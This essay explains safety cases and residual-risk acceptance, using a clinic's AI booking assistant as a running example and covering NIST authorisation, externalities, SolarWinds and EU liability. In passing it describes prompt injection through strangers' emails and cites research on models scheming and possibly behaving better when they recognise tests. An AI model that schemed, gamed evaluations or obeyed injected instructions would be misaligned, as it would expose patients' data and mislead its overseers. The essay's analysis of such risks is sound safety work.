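When no single measurement can show whether a system is safe enough, engineers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, an argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the makers of aircraft, railways and medical equipment later adopted them.

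Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe how safety engineers build one. A safety case for the clinic's assistant might contain these parts:

- The goal is that strangers' emails will not cause the assistant to reveal a patient's booking more than once in a thousand years of use. The case also describes the setting, including which model the clinic uses and what it can reach.
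- The hazards are the ways in which this could go wrong, such as a hidden instruction in an email or a mistake in the access rules.
- The argument explains why the clinic has controlled each hazard. For example, the assistant can open only the bookings of the patient who has logged in, so a successful injection reveals nothing about anybody else.
- The evidence supports each step, and might include a proof about the access rules, the results of attacks by testers, and records of past incidents.
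- The remaining risk goes on record, so that the risk owner can decide whether to accept it.

Because the access rules limit the damage when the model fails to resist a malicious email, the clinic doesn't have to show whether that happens once in 10,000 emails or once in a million. It needs evidence about the small piece of ordinary code that enforces those rules, and engineers know how to test such code and prove claims about it. If the assistant needed access to every booking, the argument would depend on the model's own resistance, and the clinic would again have to rely on attack success rates it couldn't trust.

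AI developers have been interested in safety cases since 2024. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both mention them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published outlines of several. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. It uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what risk is acceptable before a safety case can be judged.

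Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but not enough of the method. Their main objection is that safety cases for AI usually start after training. Developers test the finished model, fail to find dangerous behaviour, and argue that it is safe to release. Aircraft safety depends on more than passing the manufacturer's tests. Engineers reduce the chance of a crash through decisions they make from the beginning of the design, and they continue to look for problems until the aircraft goes out of service.

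Feakins and colleagues also find faults in particular arguments. One outline attaches test results directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument explaining why those results would justify the claim. Another proposal counts a harm as catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who should decide.

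Some AI researchers doubt the safety-case method itself. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers may reason badly when they set out to write a safety case, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to justify a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development, but a company under pressure to release a model may not use the method this way.

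This criticism came six months before OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on safety cases, but the same questions apply to that proposal: whether the argument begins before training, whether it shows how each test supports each claim, and who sets the acceptable level of risk.

The hardest case is a failure that could kill everyone. Engineers usually assess a risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of such a failure would seem to be infinite, so even a negligible probability would make the risk unacceptable. They turn to a principle from British safety law, under which the owner must reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. But to apply this principle, a developer has to estimate how much another safeguard would reduce the risk, and there are no loss records for a failure that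 has never happened.

A low rate of bad behaviour in tests does not by itself show that the remaining risk is small. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research used a training method to reduce the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent in tests. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. If the rate were 1 percent in ordinary use, a developer that ran the model a million times a day could expect 10,000 cases daily. The actual rate could be much lower, because the tests may have provoked scheming far more often than ordinary use would, or higher, because the model may have recognised the tests and behaved better than usual. A safety case would need evidence of how the test rate compares with the rate in ordinary use before anyone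 could judge whether the risk is small.

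## Who may accept the remaining risk, and who bears the loss?

Even with an accurate estimate of the remaining risk, somebody has to decide whether to run the system. At the clinic, the senior partner decides, but the patients may lose more than the clinic does if there is a breach.

### What a risk acceptance contains

Many organisations keep a risk register, a list of known risks and what they have decided to do about each one. Suppose the clinic learns that anyone on its office network can read bookings without a password, and the vendor can't supply a fix until March. The entry might look like this:

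| Part of the entry | What the clinic writes |
|---|---|
| Risk | Someone on the office network reads patients' bookings |
| Risk owner | The senior partner |
| Reason for accepting it | The fix arrives in March, and closing the system until then would stop online booking |
| Assumption about attackers | They have to be in the building or control an office computer |
| Compensating controls | Visitors use a separate network, and the administrator checks the access log every week |
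| Expiry date | 31 March |
| Earlier review | As soon as the vendor releases the fix or anyone reports an attack |

The entry states its assumption about attackers so that someone can later check whether it still holds. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) recommends recording how much time and skill a judgment assumes an attacker has. It also warns that a list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws may be worth more to an attacker than the source code, so the clinic should restrict who can read its register.

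ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, contains a general version of this procedure. The consultancy High Table reproduces the requirement in its guide, *ISO 27001:2022 Clause 6.1.3 Information Security Risk Treatment*. The organisation must write a plan for treating its risks, get the risk owners to approve the plan and accept the residual risks, and keep records. The clause sets no expiry date, so the clinic has to add one.

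The US government has a stricter procedure for its own systems, which NIST sets out in its risk management framework:

1. The system's owner assembles the security plan, the results of tests, and a list of planned repairs with dates.
2. A senior manager called the authorising official reviews these documents and consults whoever oversees risk for the whole agency.
3. The official decides which risks the owner must reduce first. Any risk the official accepts stays in the record, and staff watch for changes in it.
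4. The official authorises the system or refuses. An authorisation comes with conditions and an end date, or with regular reviews if the agency monitors the system continuously.

Only the official may accept the risk. NIST (2021) explains that a representative can do the official's other work but can't make this decision. It also says the official can't be the system's owner, because that would create a conflict of interest. The clinic might have this conflict if the senior partner both wants online booking and accepts its risks.

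The official must consider harm to individuals, other organisations and the country, as well as to the agency. The clinic considers only its own costs, so the official's duty is wider, but the official still works for the agency and doesn't personally bear the losses outside it.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) is replacing its three-year authorisations with continuous ones. According to its *Ongoing Authorization (OA)*, the authorising official and the manager responsible for the system both sign a memo, and the system then has one of four statuses. If repairs are slow, the system can move from green to yellow, which requires a formal repair plan, and then to red, which leads to a review by executives. If the problems continue, CMS revokes the authorisation and retires the system. CMS leaders can also move a system up at any time, so the outcome depends partly on their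 judgment.

### How teams decide to ship

Decisions in software companies are often less orderly. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026) reviews 57 studies that collected evidence directly from practitioners. In several, teams did security checks in whatever time was left after building new features, or postponed them when a release was close. Three studies found that people were unsure who should repair flaws or answer for security decisions. A product can therefore ship with a known flaw that nobody has formally accepted. Three studies out of 57 don't show how common this uncertainty is, since many of the others were about different questions.

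Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025), in *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, interviewed 19 people from 12 German companies. High cost was the organisational problem mentioned most often (seven times), and five mentions concerned conflicts between security and other requirements. One manager said customers never dare to say they don't need security, but features often get higher priority.

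Customers also influence which protections a company builds. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) found in fourteen interviews that once the essential protections exist, companies prioritize what most customers want or ask for. Few of the companies had a structured way of choosing. The vendor's customer is the clinic, so the patients may have no say in these choices even though they have the most to lose.

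Contracts can leave no one responsible for repairing a flaw. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports interviews with hosting providers, which run other people's websites on their own machines. The providers often saw reported flaws as outside their responsibility and refused to repair them, citing their contracts. If the clinic assumes that its host repairs everything on the server, there may be flaws that neither of them repairs.

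There is less evidence about executives. *Data Driven Approaches to Cybersecurity Governance for Board Decision-Making* (2023) cites a 2007 study which found that a board's perception of risk influences the security its organisation plans and adopts. In a small study at one company, *Investigate how developers and managers view security design in software* (2023) found that managers and developers may also see their situation differently. It recommends that they agree on the level of security they want before anyone writes requirements.

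Approval can also depend on who argues best. *Stakeholder Criteria in Technical Debt Decision-Making* (2026) examines how teams decide to take shortcuts that will make later work harder. It lists negotiation, persuasion and consensus among the ways a shortcut becomes acceptable within an organisation. These studies rely mostly on what people say about their own work, so they are better evidence of the pressures on a decision than of how often managers overrule their security staff.

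### Acceptances that nobody reviews

Sistany argues that a decision to postpone a repair usually becomes permanent, because the flaw goes back into the queue behind newer work and people rarely reconsider it. He offers no measurements but gives a plausible reason why such repairs get harder to start. Once a product is on sale, the vendor may have to repair several versions and wait for customers to upgrade, so the repair costs more than it would have before release.

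He proposes that vendors report release coverage, the share of confirmed flaws they repaired before shipping a product. If the clinic's vendor confirmed 100 flaws, repaired 60 and put compensating controls around another 25, its coverage would be 60 percent, because compensating controls don't count as repairs. A named person would then have to accept the other 40 flaws in writing, with a date for reviewing them.

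A vendor could raise this figure by searching less. If it had confirmed only 70 flaws and repaired the same 60, its coverage would be 86 percent, but the product would be no safer. Sistany therefore wants vendors to report what they searched and how, along with the percentage.

In Help Net Security's *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance and the limits of patching*, Brian Blakley, head of security at the investment firm Bellini Capital, similarly advises companies never to count accepting a risk as fixing it, because a signature records the decision but leaves the company exposed. He also recommends scoring a project again after launch, in case it has created unexpected costs.

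Blakley extends this to AI agents. His company's rule is that the business owner who authorised an agent answers for what it does, while the technology and security chiefs answer for their own controls. If a human employee would need approval to disclose a customer's data, an agent can't disclose it without approval either. Under this rule, the clinic's senior partner would have to answer for an AI assistant that cancelled the wrong appointments.

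### When the patients lose more than the clinic

A careful procedure can still produce a bad decision for the people outside it. On its own figures, the clinic should spend $100,000 on security and accept a 0.2 chance of a $1,000,000 breach. Suppose the same breach would cost its patients a further $3,000,000, for example because some of them lose their jobs:

| Clinic's spending | Chance of a breach | Clinic's spending plus its expected loss | Patients' expected loss | Total |
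|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.20 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| $200,000 | 0.13 | $333,000 | $400,000 | $733,000 |
| $300,000 | 0.10 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| $400,000 | 0.08 | $480,000 | $240,000 | $720,000 |

The best amount to spend for everyone together is $300,000, which reduces the chance of a breach to 0.1. On average, spending $300,000 instead of $100,000 leaves the clinic $100,000 worse off and the patients $300,000 better off. If the clinic considers only its own money, it will stop at $100,000, even when its estimates are perfect and the partner fills in every line of the register.

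An externality is a cost that falls on somebody who had no part in the decision. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson argued that bad incentives explain insecurity at least as well as bad technology does. His main example was fraud at cash machines. American banks had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reported that banks in these countries became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, although they spent more on security.

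The countries' banks may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the refund rule caused the difference. But it fits the clinic's case. The American rule made the organisation that could improve the machines pay when they failed.

### Making the decision-maker pay

If the clinic had to compensate its patients in full, a breach would cost it $4,000,000 and it would choose to spend $300,000 on security. If patients recovered only a third of their losses, the clinic would spend only about $183,000, leaving a 0.14 chance of a breach. Patients may recover little because they can't tell which organisation leaked their data, or because each loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. A clinic with only $1,200,000 also can't pay for $4,000,000 of harm, even if a court orders it to.

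Compulsory insurance would make it more likely that patients are compensated for their losses, and premiums that fall as security improves would give the clinic a reason to invest in security. Sistany points out that insurers would need to price the flaws that a vendor knows about but hasn't repaired, and vendors don't currently report how many there are.

Disclosing a breach lets patients watch for fraud or leave the clinic, and the prospect of losing them gives the clinic a reason to prevent breaches. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that American laws requiring companies to announce breaches had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. That reduction is useful but small, and an announcement comes too late to prevent harm that patients can't undo.

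Under the Cyber Resilience Act, as Sistany notes, a vendor that finds a flaw and postpones the repair does not have to report the flaw until someone exploits it. The duty to report could instead start when the vendor finds the flaw, but that would give vendors a reason to search less for flaws. CISA's directive for federal agencies largely avoids this problem. An agency's deadline can start when its own scan finds a flaw, but its scanners automatically send their results to a government dashboard, so CISA would notice if the agency stopped scanning.

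No regulator has a comparable view inside software companies. Sistany suggests several ways to provide one, such as giving auditors access or adding a condition to purchase contracts. Contracts are probably the quickest, because a buyer can ask for a vendor's release coverage without waiting for a new law. A small clinic may have too little bargaining power to get an answer, but a government or a hospital chain might succeed.

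Outside auditors can check claims that buyers can't, but they may have an incentive to be lenient. Anderson observed in *Why Information Security is Hard* that vendors pay for their own Common Criteria evaluations and can look for the most lenient laboratory. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor, or by making the auditor pay when a careless approval leads to losses.

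### SolarWinds and Europe's new liability rules

The litigation over SolarWinds, an American software company, shows how hard it can be to hold a company accountable for weak security. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management program. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

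In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors. The company's website described strong passwords and access controls, but according to the SEC, internal documents showed that employees knew of serious weaknesses. One from September 2020 included a warning that the company was finding security issues faster than its engineers could resolve them.

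Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He rejected the SEC's argument that a law on internal accounting controls also covers cybersecurity, but he let the fraud claim about the website statement continue. In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. The SEC said that dropping the case didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

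SolarWinds had agreed in 2022 to pay shareholders $26 million to settle a separate lawsuit. Both cases were about what investors had been told, and neither could compensate the customers whose networks the hackers entered. Such cases punish companies for misdescribing their security, so they encourage companies to claim less about it as well as to improve it. The SEC's case also exposed a security manager to personal liability, although people in that job often can't set the budget or stop a release.

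The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from manufacturers, and it covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't reduce its liability because a hacker exploited the flaw, and it can be liable for failing to supply a security update. The directive exempts free and open-source software provided outside a business.

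A vendor can be liable for a defect it never found, even if it wasn't careless, so it gains less by refusing to look for flaws. But Sistany describes a flaw that a vendor rated, documented and postponed as unusually good evidence against the vendor, so a company's lawyers may advise it to write less down.

The Directive would also leave much of the clinic's externality in place. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. That includes a fatal dose from an insulin pump with a security flaw, but not a leak of private information alone. The patient who loses her job would have to rely on other law, such as the EU's data protection rules, which allow claims against organisations that break them.

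### Accepting a risk on the public's behalf

The clinic can tell its patients about a risk and let those who object book by telephone. People can't avoid the risks of a powerful AI model this way, because it may harm them even if they have never used it. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked it.

The developer usually accepts the remaining risk itself. Under Microsoft's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, executives or their delegates decide whether a model's benefits "outweigh any residual risk". A US federal agency couldn't let a delegate make that decision. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 75 percent for identifying its risk owners. Naming the person who decides makes it easier to hold somebody responsible, but these executives work for the company that profits from the release.

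van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, propose conditions for accepting the residual risk of robots that keep learning after people start using them. Misalignment here means that a robot acts against human values. Van Lier and colleagues think that nobody can rule this out completely, but they deny that a risk is acceptable merely because it is unavoidable. They set three conditions:

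- The risk is limited. Developers have to consider how many people it could affect, how vulnerable those people are, and whether anyone could reverse the harm, as well as its probability and severity.
- The risk is justified. This depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation.
- The judgment is open to revision. People can reassess the risk as they learn more, and stop using the robot if necessary.

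For the clinic's assistant, the first condition might allow a wrong appointment every week, because a receptionist can correct it, but not a leak of addiction records once in ten years. Under the second, patients' continued use of the assistant isn't enough to justify its risks, because patients may not know about the risks or may have no other clinic nearby. Van Lier and colleagues would introduce robots in stages, testing them in public settings before anyone uses one at home, so that people can change their plans before the harm spreads.

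These conditions are more demanding than a comparison of total costs and benefits, because even a small risk can fail them if it falls entirely on people who gain nothing. But they don't settle who should decide for the public. Developers can't ask everyone who might be affected by a model, and requiring unanimous consent would give each person a veto. Elected governments can claim to decide on their citizens' behalf, but a model released in one country can harm people in another.

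Some developers have promised to give outsiders more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

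The legal requirements for outside evaluation are limited. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to use independent evaluators for their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. California's SB-53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but not to commission an audit. Either way, the developer still decides whether to release the model, although regulators may be able to act afterwards.

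There are good reasons to leave that decision with developers. They know their models best, and few outsiders have the skill to evaluate them. Giving more people access to a model's weights creates more ways to steal them. A regulator may be too cautious, because the public will blame it for a disaster but seldom notice a useful medicine that arrives late. A slow approval process could also delay an urgent security fix.

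These arguments support relying on developers' knowledge more than they support letting developers decide whether their own systems' risk is acceptable. In US agencies, the system's owner already supplies the evidence and another official accepts the risk. A regulator could make that decision for the few models that might cause very large harm, and leave routine updates to the developer. It would need evidence that the developer hadn't selected, and it would have to verify repairs itself, which METR and Redwood Research had not done at OpenAI.
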